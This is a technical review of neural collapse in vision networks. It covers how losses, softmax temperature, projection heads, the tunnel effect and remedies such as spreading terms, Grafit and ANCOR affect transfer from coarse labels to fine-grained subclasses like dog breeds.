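In theory, features collapse on a slower time scale than the network fits its training data. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, derive both time scales for gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$. The training loss falls below a small threshold $\epsilon_1$, and the within-class variance becomes small to within about $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, after numbers of steps of order

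$$\tau_1\sim\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau_2\sim\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}.$$

The fitting time does not depend on the weight decay $\lambda$, but cutting $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the collapse time ten times longer. The theorem gives times that are sufficient, so collapse may happen earlier. It assumes squared-error loss and a plain fully connected network with a smooth activation function.

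Sakamoto and Sato's main experiments used a four-layer network on MNIST, with initial weights eight times the usual size, which is known to delay generalisation. Within-class variance fell long after the network had fitted its training images, and it fell sooner with stronger weight decay. Engineers who stop ImageNet training at the best held-out accuracy may be stopping too early for collapse to occur.

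Before a network has fitted its data, however, longer training may not tighten the classes. In one of Kornblith and colleagues' cross-entropy runs, class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 and then declined. With the other losses they tried, it kept rising or levelled off.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues attribute incomplete collapse to task difficulty, early stopping and data augmentation. Difficulty covers the number of classes, the number of images and how varied the images are, and their comparison of MNIST with ImageNet changes all three at once. Galanti's team had already found that features varied less on the pretraining classes when there were fewer classes. But having few classes doesn't guarantee collapse, since Hill and colleagues saw none with two or three.

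Kornblith and colleagues found that stronger augmentation hardly changed class separation. Adding AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions, moved the class-separation index only from 0.349 to 0.353. Augmentation could still plausibly matter, because crops and flips make the images of a class more varied. All their networks were trained with random crops and flips, so the effect of using no augmentation remains an open question.

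Softmax temperature has a much larger effect. The cosine softmax loss rescales the features and the class weight vectors to length 1, then scores each class by the cosine between them divided by a temperature $\tau$. Suppose an image's cosine with the right class is 0.1 higher than with each of the other 999 classes. At $\tau=0.01$, the right class's score is higher by 10, and the loss is only about 0.04. At $\tau=0.08$, the score is higher by only 1.25, and the loss is about 5.7. Bringing the loss back to 0.04 would require a cosine difference of 0.8, so the features must lie much closer to their own class's weight vector, and features of images in the same class can vary less. When Kornblith and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.08, the index rose from 0.236 to 0.770.

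*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports the same tendency across several architectures and datasets. Its experiments vary the size of the scores at the start of training, and a higher temperature makes these scores smaller. Networks that started with smaller scores ended up with more compressed features, which generalised less well to data unlike the training set.

### Nine losses and what they do to transfer

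Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether losses that raise ImageNet accuracy also produce better features for other tasks. They trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine losses:

- ordinary cross-entropy;
- label smoothing, which asks for a little less than full confidence in the right class;
- a sigmoid loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question;
- dropout, which randomly switches off some of the final features during training;
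- extra weight decay on the final layer;
- a penalty on large scores;
- a loss that rescales each image's scores to a fixed length;
- cosine softmax;
- squared error.

They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes on eight other datasets. The table gives results for Stanford Cars (196 car models) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 cat and dog breeds). The rows run from least to most class separation, and accuracies are in per cent.

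| Pretraining loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Cars, probe | Pets, probe | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Rescaled scores | 0.517 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Extra weight decay | 0.572 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
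| Penalty on scores | 0.601 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

These are 2020 results for a mid-sized network, and better ImageNet models exist now. Every alternative to cross-entropy in the table did at least slightly better on ImageNet but worse on Cars. Cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher than cross-entropy on ImageNet and 23.6 points lower on Cars.

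The more a loss separated the classes, the worse its features tended to transfer. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy on the eight datasets was $-0.93$, where $-1$ would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The pattern held for another architecture, Inception v3, on which cosine softmax lowered Cars accuracy from 64.4 to 38.0. It also held on a large set of chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. Cross-entropy features were the best or tied for best on all five conditions tested there.

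The nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so the temperature experiment, which changes only the temperature of one loss, is better evidence. As $\tau$ rose from 0.04 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and Cars accuracy fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent, while ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5 and 77.6 per cent. The networks with higher temperatures did equally well on ImageNet, so poor training can't explain their worse features.

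Greater separation did help in one case, relearning ImageNet itself. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final classifier and trained a new one on 40,000 images that the network had not seen. Cross-entropy features now did worst, and those with more class separation did substantially better. Kornblith and colleagues describe the more separated features as overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than the pretraining images.

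The car results come closer to coarse-to-fine transfer than most tests on new classes do. ImageNet has a few broad labels for cars, such as "sports car" and "minivan", but no separate label for any of the 196 car models. A loss that draws all sports cars together is therefore likely to shrink the differences between car models.

None of these networks had collapsed in the sense of the theorems. Even the squared-error networks, which had by far the worst features, kept about 15 per cent of their variance inside the classes. So features can lose much of their usefulness for finer tasks while NC1 is still far from zero. But the low probe scores don't prove that the networks had lost the information about cars. Kornblith and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation from 45 values, so the probes could use large weights, but they had only about 42 training photographs per car model to distinguish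 a small real difference from noise.

### Why the breeds hardly suffer

Cosine softmax lowered accuracy on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, by only 0.9 points, from 92.0 to 91.1, most likely because ImageNet's labels already separate breeds. Of the 37 breeds in Pets, 25 correspond directly to an ImageNet class. Kornblith and colleagues measured the overlap by mapping an ImageNet classifier's predictions to the classes of each new dataset, without any further training. This gave 71.2 per cent accuracy on Pets and 4.0 per cent on Cars.

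For most of the breeds, the pretraining and downstream labels are therefore the same. A loss that pulls each ImageNet class together also produces collapse on the downstream labels, and in Li and colleagues' experiments this collapse was associated with higher accuracy.

Results on Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, count against the alternative explanation that Pets is too easy a dataset to show any damage. Cross-entropy features reached 94.0 per cent on Flowers, more than on Pets, but only one Flowers class matches an ImageNet class. With cosine softmax, accuracy on Flowers fell to about 75 per cent. The number of errors therefore roughly quadrupled, compared with a rise of about a tenth on Pets. CIFAR-10, nine of whose ten classes overlap with ImageNet, lost only 2.5 points. Pets was also the only dataset on which slightly more separation than cross-entropy provides consistently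 helped.

This explanation is an interpretation, because Kornblith and colleagues did not vary the labels. The datasets differ in size, image quality and resemblance to ImageNet as well as in class overlap. Overlap protects only partly, since squared error cut accuracy on Pets to 84.7 per cent. A direct test would merge all of ImageNet's dog breeds into one label, train one network with cross-entropy and another with cosine softmax, and compare the two on breeds. Another test, which needs no retraining, would split the existing Pets scores between the 25 breeds with an ImageNet label and the 12 without. If the interpretation is right, the company's network, trained only on "dog", "cat" and "horse", would transfer to breeds much as ImageNet networks transfer to car models.

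### Damage in the last blocks

To find which layers the losses affect, Kornblith and colleagues compared networks layer by layer using centred kernel alignment. This method measures how similar the features of every pair of images are within each network, then compares the pattern of similarities between two networks. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the features does not change the result.

ResNet-50 networks trained with different losses were very similar through most of their layers and differed consistently only from about block 13 of 16. The share of non-zero features was also similar across losses in the early stages, but at the final layer it was 92.8 per cent with cross-entropy and below 25 per cent with rescaled scores, cosine softmax and squared error.

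Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, and on Cars it closed the accuracy gap between pretraining losses. Networks pretrained with cross-entropy and with cosine softmax both reached 91.3 per cent. Those pretrained with squared error reached 91.4 per cent, up from 15.3 with frozen features.

Over all eight datasets, fine-tuned accuracy averaged 86.2 per cent after pretraining with cross-entropy and 85.1 after cosine softmax. Most of that gap comes from SUN397, a scene dataset, where the scores were 63.4 and 56.9. SUN397 has 50 training photographs per class, slightly more than Cars, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why fine-tuning closed the gap on Cars but not on SUN397.

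In Hong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the disadvantage of coarse labels persisted after fine-tuning on over a million images. This may be because changing the loss mainly alters the last few blocks, while changing the labels also alters what the earlier blocks learn. Nobody has yet compared networks trained on coarse and fine labels layer by layer in the same way.

### The tunnel effect

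If the last layers hurt transfer, features from an earlier layer should transfer better. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, tested this by fitting a linear probe at every layer of networks trained on small images. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the features. Distances shrank within classes and grew between them, and the number of directions with appreciable variation fell to about the number of classes.

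They then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and dropped inside it. Making a fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel, because the number of layers needed to separate the classes stayed the same. Networks trained on fewer classes also had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on new data began to fall at an earlier layer.

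This compression starts much earlier than neural collapse. Within the first 75 training steps, the features in the deeper layers had shrunk to about as many directions as there were classes, so using an early checkpoint of such a network would not avoid the tunnel. However, the count ignores directions with less than a thousandth of the largest direction's variation, so it could miss a small but consistent difference between subclasses.

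Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the tunnel effect extends beyond small images. They trained 64 networks, fitted 8,604 probes, and measured what share of the best layer's accuracy on new datasets remained at the last layer before the classifier. Less than 80 per cent remained in 39 networks, which they count as a strong tunnel, while four networks had practically no tunnel.

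The number of pretraining classes had the largest effect on how much accuracy survived. With 10,000 training images in total, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images without adding classes did much less. Random crops and flips raised the share of accuracy that survived from 64 to 78 per cent on average. Larger images also raised it, but extra depth lowered it. In one family of networks, going from 11 layers to 17 cut the share from 89 to 69 per cent.

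Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Six had no tunnel, and two ResNet-50s had a weak one. One of those two was trained without labels, so class labels can't be the only cause of tunnels. Strong late-layer compression thus seems to occur mainly in networks trained on small images and few classes, as in many class-collapse experiments. The company's network would have few classes, even if its photographs were large.

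Both teams probed for new classes rather than subclasses of a training class, so it is uncertain how much an earlier layer would help the kennel club. Earlier layers keep more of the variation among dogs, but breeds may be harder to separate there with a linear probe because the network has not yet combined simple patterns into useful ones. Researchers discard a projection head after training for a related reason.

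### Which current backbones still learn from class labels

Most of the newest general-purpose vision backbones are trained without class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and AIMv2 learns by predicting the next piece of an image and its caption. Researchers still use older networks trained on labels. Hill and colleagues started from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in December 2025, and vision transformers trained on ImageNet's labels are still a standard for comparison. Some specialised models, such as Perch 2.0 for animal sounds, also depend on labels. These examples don't show how common each kind of training is, but the labels are usually fine-grained, with a thousand classes or more.

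In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared label-trained vision transformers (ViTs) with these three newer families on 18 datasets. For each network, they measured how much more accurate a probe is at the best place in the network than at the usual one, the output of the last block. The table covers the models with 307 million parameters and gives accuracies in per cent, with the gain from the best place in brackets.

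| Backbone | Uses class labels | Average of 18 datasets | Aircraft models | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 66.0 (+4.4) | 49.6 (+6.2) | 85.4 (+4.8) |
| DINOv2 | no | 78.0 (+2.4) | 70.3 (+6.5) | 91.4 (+1.4) |
| DINOv3 | no | 79.8 (+1.7) | 78.9 (+4.1) | 94.8 (0.0) |
| AIMv2 | no | 79.4 (+1.8) | 74.1 (+3.8) | 95.1 (+0.6) |

The label-trained ViT gains most on average, as we'd expect if class labels compress its final features more. But all four networks gain on aircraft models, and DINOv2 gains slightly more there than the ViT. Much of the improvement also comes from within the last block rather than from an earlier one. Probing the wider intermediate layer inside the last block gives the ViT 2.3 of its 4.4 points. A wider layer gives a probe more features to use, so this gain need not reflect collapse.

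The gains are somewhat overstated, because Odonnat and colleagues used test accuracy to pick the best place in the network. They also averaged the features over image patches and left out the summary vector that ViTs normally use for classification, which may have lowered the ViT's starting scores.

Choosing a better layer closes only a small part of the gap between backbones. At its best layer, the ViT reaches 55.8 per cent on aircraft, 23 points below DINOv3 at its last block. The newer models were trained on different and generally much larger image collections, so the comparison can't show how much of that gap comes from class labels.

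## Whether preventing collapse restores fine-grained accuracy

To test whether collapse causes the loss of fine-grained accuracy, it is better to change how a network trains than to compare trained networks, which also differ in other ways. If collapse is the cause, limiting it should restore that accuracy. However, most remedies also teach the network something new, so either change could explain a gain.

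### A loss that pushes classmates apart

Chen and colleagues designed a remedy for the collapse that SupCon encourages. They keep SupCon and add a term that works only inside a coarse class. For a photograph with features $z_i$ and an altered copy with features $z_i'$, the term is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other photographs in the batch with the same coarse label. The term is low when a beagle's photograph lies close to its own altered copy and far from all other dogs, whether beagles or whippets. Cats and horses do not appear in it. The total loss gives this spreading term a weight of $\alpha$ and SupCon a weight of $1-\alpha$.

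The two terms favour incompatible arrangements, so the best compromise is hard to find exactly. For two coarse classes, Chen and colleagues instead compare three candidates: full collapse, an even spread over the whole sphere, and an arrangement in which each class occupies two points, at an angle $\theta$ on either side of its simplex corner. The best angle satisfies

$$\sin^2\theta=\frac{\tau}{2}\log\frac{3\alpha-1}{3-3\alpha}.$$

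At $\alpha=2/3$ the logarithm is zero and the two points merge, so splitting a class this way lowers the loss only above that weight. Above a second limit, the even spread may give a lower loss still. With 128 features and a temperature of 0.1, the second limit is about 0.68, so the theorem covers a very narrow range, in which the two points are at most about 7 degrees apart. Measurements on CIFAR-10 showed a similar sequence as $\alpha$ rose: collapse, a small region of spread, and then near-uniformity.

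### Why spread is not enough

Suppose the loss has split the dogs between two points. The loss does not determine which dogs go to which point. If a beagle and a whippet swap features, and their augmented copies swap too, the loss contains the same cosines between the same coarse labels, so its value does not change. The beagles could occupy one point and the whippets the other, or each point could hold half of each breed. The features are equally spread out in both arrangements, but a linear probe for breed would always be right in the first and right half the time in the second.

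Chen and colleagues prove this invariance for a network that can place any photograph anywhere. A real network tends to give similar photographs similar features, which can keep the beagles together. Another of their theorems shows why this matters. Let $\sigma$ be the average distance of a breed's features from the breed's mean, and $s$ the spread of "dog". For two equally common and equally wide breeds, and leaving out the terms for sampling error and the required margin, the bound becomes

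$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma/s}{c\,(4-2\sigma/s)},$$

where $c$ is a constant no larger than 1. A ratio $\sigma/s$ of 0.1 limits the error to 2.6 per cent at best. A ratio of 1, where each breed is as scattered as dogs in general, gives at least 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The highest ratios Chen and colleagues measured were 1.94 with SupCon and 1.05 with the spreading loss. For subclasses with ratios like these, the bound guarantees nothing. It explains why tight subclasses help, but it doesn't predict how accurate a probe will be.

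An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the argument more directly. Without data augmentation, the extra term has no altered copies of an image to pull together, so it only pushes images of the same class apart. Removing augmentation cut subclass accuracy from 77.1 to 41.7 per cent, ten points below SupCon alone with augmentation, although the features were still spread out. However, augmentation helps most image networks, and the experiment did not test SupCon alone without it, so some of the drop may be unrelated to how the subclasses cluster.

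### What the spreading term restores

The table gives linear-probe accuracy on subclasses, in per cent, from the same 2022 experiments as the SupCon baseline.

| Dataset | SupCon | SupCon with spreading term | Autoencoder alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 49.8 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 59.7 |
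| MNIST | 95.4 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 43.9 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 15.0 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 7.8 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The spreading term adds 7.3 points on average over the first five datasets. Most of that comes from CIFAR-10, where it adds 25.3 points, compared with 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Without CIFAR-10, the average gain is 2.8 points. The term helps most where SupCon had hurt fine-grained accuracy most, as we would expect if collapse caused the loss.

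But the comparison with SupCon overstates the benefit of the spreading loss. On CIFAR-10, dropping SupCon and keeping cross-entropy recovers 19.3 of the 25.3 points. Replacing SupCon with label-free InfoNCE gave 77.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 60.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, slightly better than the spreading loss on both. These results are good evidence that, when there are two coarse classes, SupCon destroys subclass information by pulling together examples of the same class, but much weaker evidence that ordinary classifiers need a spreading term.

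The full method gains 11.1 points over SupCon on average, but much of that comes from an autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from it, so the vector has to keep details that the coarse label ignores. Chen and colleagues trained it as a separate network, with a coarse-label classifier attached, and gave the probe features from both networks. The autoencoder therefore improves the probe by adding a second source of information, without making the contrastive features any less collapsed.

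The autoencoder alone beats SupCon by 8.4 points on average, a larger gain than the spreading term gives. On CIFAR-10, adding SupCon's features to the autoencoder's raises accuracy only from 71.4 to 71.7 per cent. Reconstructing images also adds little there, since cross-entropy alone scored 71.1 per cent. Reconstruction helps more on CIFAR-100, where the autoencoder reached 62.9 per cent and cross-entropy alone reached 54.2 per cent.

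### Mixing in a label-free loss

A simpler remedy adds a label-free contrastive loss to SupCon. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* gives a theoretical reason to combine the two, which is that a label-free loss can also drop useful features. If the network has few outputs, the simplest solution to the label-free loss keeps the features that vary most from photograph to photograph, so strong differences in background can make the network lose the feature that separates dogs from cats. In their linear model, Xue and colleagues choose feature strengths at which SupCon loses the coat feature and the label-free loss loses the species feature. They prove that the minimum-norm solution for a fixed mixture of the two losses keeps both features.

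A mixture with four-fifths of its weight on the supervised loss raised their CIFAR-100 subclass accuracy from 26.1 to 41.4 per cent. This 15-point gain is much larger than the gain from Chen's spreading term on the same images and labels. But the severity of the collapse limits how much a remedy can gain, and their network started much lower than Chen's. Even with the mixture, it scored below the 56.1 per cent that Chen's SupCon network reached without the spreading term.

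Another experiment by Xue and colleagues helps to locate the source of the gain. They added a random bit to the CIFAR-100 images as an easy feature that carries no information about the class. Subclass accuracy was 28.1 per cent with SupCon, 34.1 with the label-free loss and 35.7 with the mixture. Coarse accuracy, in the same order, was 61.1, 52.3 and 63.9 per cent. Using labels in the mixture therefore barely improved subclass accuracy over the label-free loss, and mainly improved coarse accuracy. Doubling the width of the label-free network raised its subclass accuracy to 38.5 per cent, above the mixture's.

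Lee and colleagues worked out in 2025 exactly how much label-free loss a mixture needs. Let $\alpha$ be its weight, $m$ the number of classes and $n$ the number of images in each. The optimum avoids class collapse if and only if

$$\alpha>\frac{mn-1+E}{mn-n+nE},\qquad E=\exp\!\Big(\frac{m}{(m-1)\tau}\Big).$$

With 20 classes, 25 images of each and a temperature of 0.1, the threshold weight is 0.0405, just above $1/25$. At a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class, the loss pulls an image towards its own copy as strongly as towards each other image in its class. So at low temperatures, a weight only slightly above $1/n$ is enough to prevent full collapse. Higher temperatures make collapse harder to avoid. With ten large classes, the threshold is 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.80 at 0.9.

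The proof requires almost as many feature dimensions as there are images, but the predicted variances matched those of a ResNet-18 with only 128 outputs. The more important limitation for the kennel club is that, at the optimum, all images of a class are equally far apart, so two beagles are as far apart as a beagle and a whippet. The mixture guarantees that images within a class spread out, but any grouping by breed has to come from the network and the photographs, as Chen's swapping argument implies.

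Lee and colleagues found that moderate within-class variance transferred best. The best of their ResNet-50s weighted the two losses equally and had a variance of 0.133. It beat nearly collapsed SupCon by only about a point on average, with leads of 0.7 on dog breeds and 2.4 on birds. These leads are small, given that bird accuracy changed by 2.5 points between neighbouring mixtures of the two losses. For a ResNet-18 transferred from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the best variances were between roughly 0.4 and 0.8, so the best amount evidently depends on the network and task.

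The team also criticises Chen's spreading term, because minimising it alone can put two dogs further apart than a dog and a cat, and recommends an ordinary label-free loss instead. Chen's experiments don't show the expected harm. SupCon with the spreading term gave 77.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 58.7 on CIFAR-100, against 77.6 and 55.7 with InfoNCE, a label-free loss.

### Learning from photographs as well as labels

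Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues started from the practical problem of having only coarse labels. In *Grafit* (2021), they trained a ResNet-50 with two losses. One makes an image's nearest neighbours share its coarse label. The other makes the network produce matching features for altered copies of the same photograph. This second loss follows BYOL, a label-free method that works without pushing different photographs apart.

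Networks trained on 127 coarse ImageNet labels were tested by classifying images into the original 1,000 classes by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 54.7 per cent with cross-entropy and 69.1 per cent with Grafit. Most of the gain came from the photograph-matching loss, which raised accuracy to 65.0 per cent when added to plain cross-entropy. On its own, that loss gave only 41.7 per cent, so the network needed the coarse labels as well.

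The cross-entropy network was far from collapsed, since features that revealed only the coarse label would have limited the score to about 13 per cent. Grafit therefore improved features that already held considerable subclass information. Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on distance, so the new loss could have raised them by enlarging small existing differences. Touvron and colleagues report a significant improvement with a linear classifier too, which suggests that larger distances do not fully explain the gain.

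Fine-tuning the networks on ImageNet's fine labels removed Grafit's advantage. Grafit reached 77.9 per cent accuracy, a close variant 78.3 and the cross-entropy network 78.1. With over a million labelled photographs, ordinary fine-tuning could supply whatever Grafit had added. The kennel club has far fewer photographs, so it would have more to gain from Grafit's better frozen features.

Grafit also can't replace fine labels. On iNaturalist 2018, its nearest-neighbour accuracy on 8,142 species was 20.4 per cent after training with six kingdom labels, 42.7 per cent with 272 order labels and 67.7 per cent with species labels. Keeping photographs distinguishable is therefore not enough to undo the effect of coarse labels.

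### Separating directions without adding distance

Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, tackle a conflict between the losses in such mixtures. Cross-entropy pulls every dog towards the class weight vector for "dog", while a contrastive loss within the class pushes dogs apart, and so away from that vector. Their method, ANCOR, removes the conflict by changing what the contrastive loss measures. For an image with features $x$ and coarse label $y$, it uses

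$$\angle x=\frac{\hat x-\hat w_y}{\|\hat x-\hat w_y\|},$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat w_y$ are the features and the class weight vector, each rescaled to length 1. If we picture the class vector as the North Pole, this angular step keeps a dog's compass direction from the pole and discards its distance. Dogs can then separate by direction while staying as close to the pole as cross-entropy wants.

If a beagle and a whippet start on opposite sides of the pole, each 0.1 away from it, and both move to within 0.001, their directions from the pole hardly change, and neither does the contrastive loss. ANCOR can therefore allow the class to shrink almost to a point, as long as the small remaining differences are orderly. It is designed more to preserve subclass structure under collapse than to prevent collapse. Bukchin and colleagues did not report within-class variance, so we can't tell how far their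 classes shrank.

The test used BREEDS, four groupings of ImageNet classes into coarse classes, with only one labelled photograph per subclass. The first grouping, LIVING-17, has 17 coarse classes of four subclasses each. When the classifier had to choose among all 68 subclasses, training on coarse labels gave 37.4 per cent accuracy. Adding the within-class contrastive loss lowered this to 36.1, and the angular step raised it to 45.1. The comparison is well controlled, because the images, labels and network are the same in all three cases. It shows that pushing apart images of the same coarse class can fail to improve subclass accuracy, and that how a loss separates them matters.

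The angular step had a smaller advantage over other combinations. A contrastive loss that pushed images away from all classes, with no angular step, reached 42.8 per cent. Only part of ANCOR's lead over training on coarse labels alone came from recognising subclasses. In tests confined to subclasses of one coarse class, where guessing gives 25 per cent, ANCOR scored 48.8 per cent, the coarse-label network 46.6 and a label-free network 47.7. ANCOR led by more when the networks had to distinguish coarse classes given one example of each, scoring 84.3 per cent against 50.8 for the coarse-label network and 27.4 for the label-free one.

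### When the classifier lacks examples

*Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changes both the network and the final classifier, because even good features may not be enough with only one labelled photograph per breed. During coarse training, the network is also trained to reconstruct its input images and to keep its final features similar to those of its intermediate layers, which retained more fine-grained information in the paper's tests. The method also uses ANCOR's contrastive loss.

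The change to the classifier reuses the photographs from coarse training. Given one labelled beagle, the method finds its likely coarse class, collects about 100 of the most similar dog photographs from the company's collection, and trains the classifier on them as additional beagles. Some will be the wrong breed, but using them together makes the classifier less dependent on the incidental details of one photograph, such as the lawn in the background.

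| Version, tested with one labelled photograph per subclass | LIVING-17 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 45.6 | 33.8 |
| With image rebuilding | 47.3 | 36.8 |
| With intermediate-layer matching as well | 48.7 | 37.4 |
| With extra examples for the classifier as well | 53.4 | 39.0 |

On LIVING-17, the extra examples add 4.7 points and the two changes to the features add 3.1. The extra examples don't change the backbone, so the features must already have contained the information behind that 4.7-point gain. A low few-shot score therefore doesn't by itself show that subclass information has been lost. On CIFAR-100, better features add more than the classifier does, at 3.6 points compared with 1.6.

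Zhao and colleagues compared the finished method with networks trained on fine labels. On CIFAR-100 the method scored 39.0 per cent and the fine-label network 31.4, although the fine-label network lacked the extra examples. The fine-label networks scored higher on the other datasets. The gap was largest on ENTITY-13, the BREEDS grouping with 20 subclasses per coarse class, where the method reached 43.2 per cent and the fine-label network 65.2.

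### A head that absorbs the collapse

All these methods add a source of information, whether altered copies, image reconstruction or extra examples. A projection head, which engineers discard after training, allows a cleaner test because it requires no new labels or loss. If the loss mainly collapses the head's output, the backbone's features should keep more variation.

Bukchin and colleagues trained the same backbones with and without such a head, on coarse labels and on fine ones. The table shows percentage accuracy when the classifier chooses among all subclasses, again given one labelled photograph of each.

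| Dataset | Subclasses per coarse class | Coarse labels, no head | Coarse labels, head | Fine labels, no head | Fine labels, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 4 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 4 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 47.7 | 39.6 |
| ENTITY-30 | 8 | 24.0 | 33.2 | 56.5 | 45.9 |
| ENTITY-13 | 20 | 17.5 | 31.2 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 27.4 | 26.2 | 28.8 | 27.0 |

On the four BREEDS datasets, the head helps after training on coarse labels and hurts after training on fine ones. We'd expect this reversal if the head protects the backbone from collapse. With fine labels, collapse draws each subclass together, which helps a classifier with one example, and the head reduces that benefit. Collapse under coarse labels draws different subclasses together, so protection from it helps. The gain after coarse training is also largest where each coarse class contains the most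 subclasses.

Even with coarse labels, the head lowers accuracy on some tasks. On LIVING-17, it raised accuracy within a coarse class from 37.0 to 46.6 per cent but lowered accuracy at recognising the coarse classes from one example from 81.4 to 50.8. When Bukchin and colleagues tested five randomly chosen subclasses at a time, which usually come from different coarse classes, accuracy fell from 85.1 to 79.3. The kennel club would want the head if every photograph it receives shows a dog. CIFAR-100 is an exception to the main pattern because the head lowered accuracy there with both kinds of label. Bukchin and colleagues used a smaller backbone and much smaller images for that dataset, and they don't explain the difference.

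They also didn't measure collapse in either network. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) measures it in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. It compares the features before and after the head in two networks, one whose class weight vectors form a fixed simplex and one that learns them.

| Class weight vectors | Features | NC1 | Error on the 100 training classes (%) | Average error on eight new datasets (%) |
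|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simplex | After the head | 0.088 | 13.6 | 84.4 |
| Fixed simplex | Before the head | 3.794 | 16.4 | 57.4 |
| Learned | After the head | 0.393 | 12.6 | 66.4 |
| Learned | Before the head | 2.175 | 15.5 | 41.9 |

Within each network, the less collapsed features are slightly worse on the training classes but about 25 points better on new datasets. With learned vectors, for example, the error on cat and dog breeds is 21.6 per cent for the less collapsed features and 43.2 per cent for the more collapsed ones. With the fixed simplex, however, the more collapsed features after the head are better at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets, with an average error of 69.5 per cent against 90.6 per cent before the head.

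The fixed-simplex network is less collapsed before the head than the other network, yet its error on new datasets is 15.6 points higher, so NC1 can't explain the difference. The head also does more than collapse its input, because each of its layers can discard or recombine features. The eight datasets contain new classes rather than subclasses of the training classes, so they don't test coarse-to-fine transfer, as experiments like Bukchin's do.

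### Stopping before collapse

Stopping early doesn't change the loss or the network, and it could have preserved the subclass accuracy that Xue's SupCon network lost late in training. But finding the best moment to stop required subclass labels, which the company doesn't have. The company would need a signal it can compute using only the coarse labels "dog", "cat" and "horse".

One possibility is Lafrance's stopping rule, which divides the squared scatter within classes by the squared scatter of the class means and checks the ratio every five epochs. Training stops when the ratio falls below 0.05, when it rises at five checks in a row, or at epoch 200. On most of the eight datasets with full-length runs, the rule stopped training within 50 epochs of the best point. On one set of sound recordings, however, accuracy peaked near epoch 85 and training ran to the limit. The rule's small gains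 were measured on the same labels used in training, so they don't establish what threshold would preserve the distinctions between breeds.

Stopping early also changes more than collapse, because the network has less time to learn anything. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran's comparison of earlier and later copies has the same problem. With ANCOR, training for 800 epochs instead of 200 improved subclass accuracy on LIVING-17 by almost 15 per cent. More training on coarse labels doesn't have to erase subclasses if another part of the loss still trains the network to tell photographs of the same class apart.
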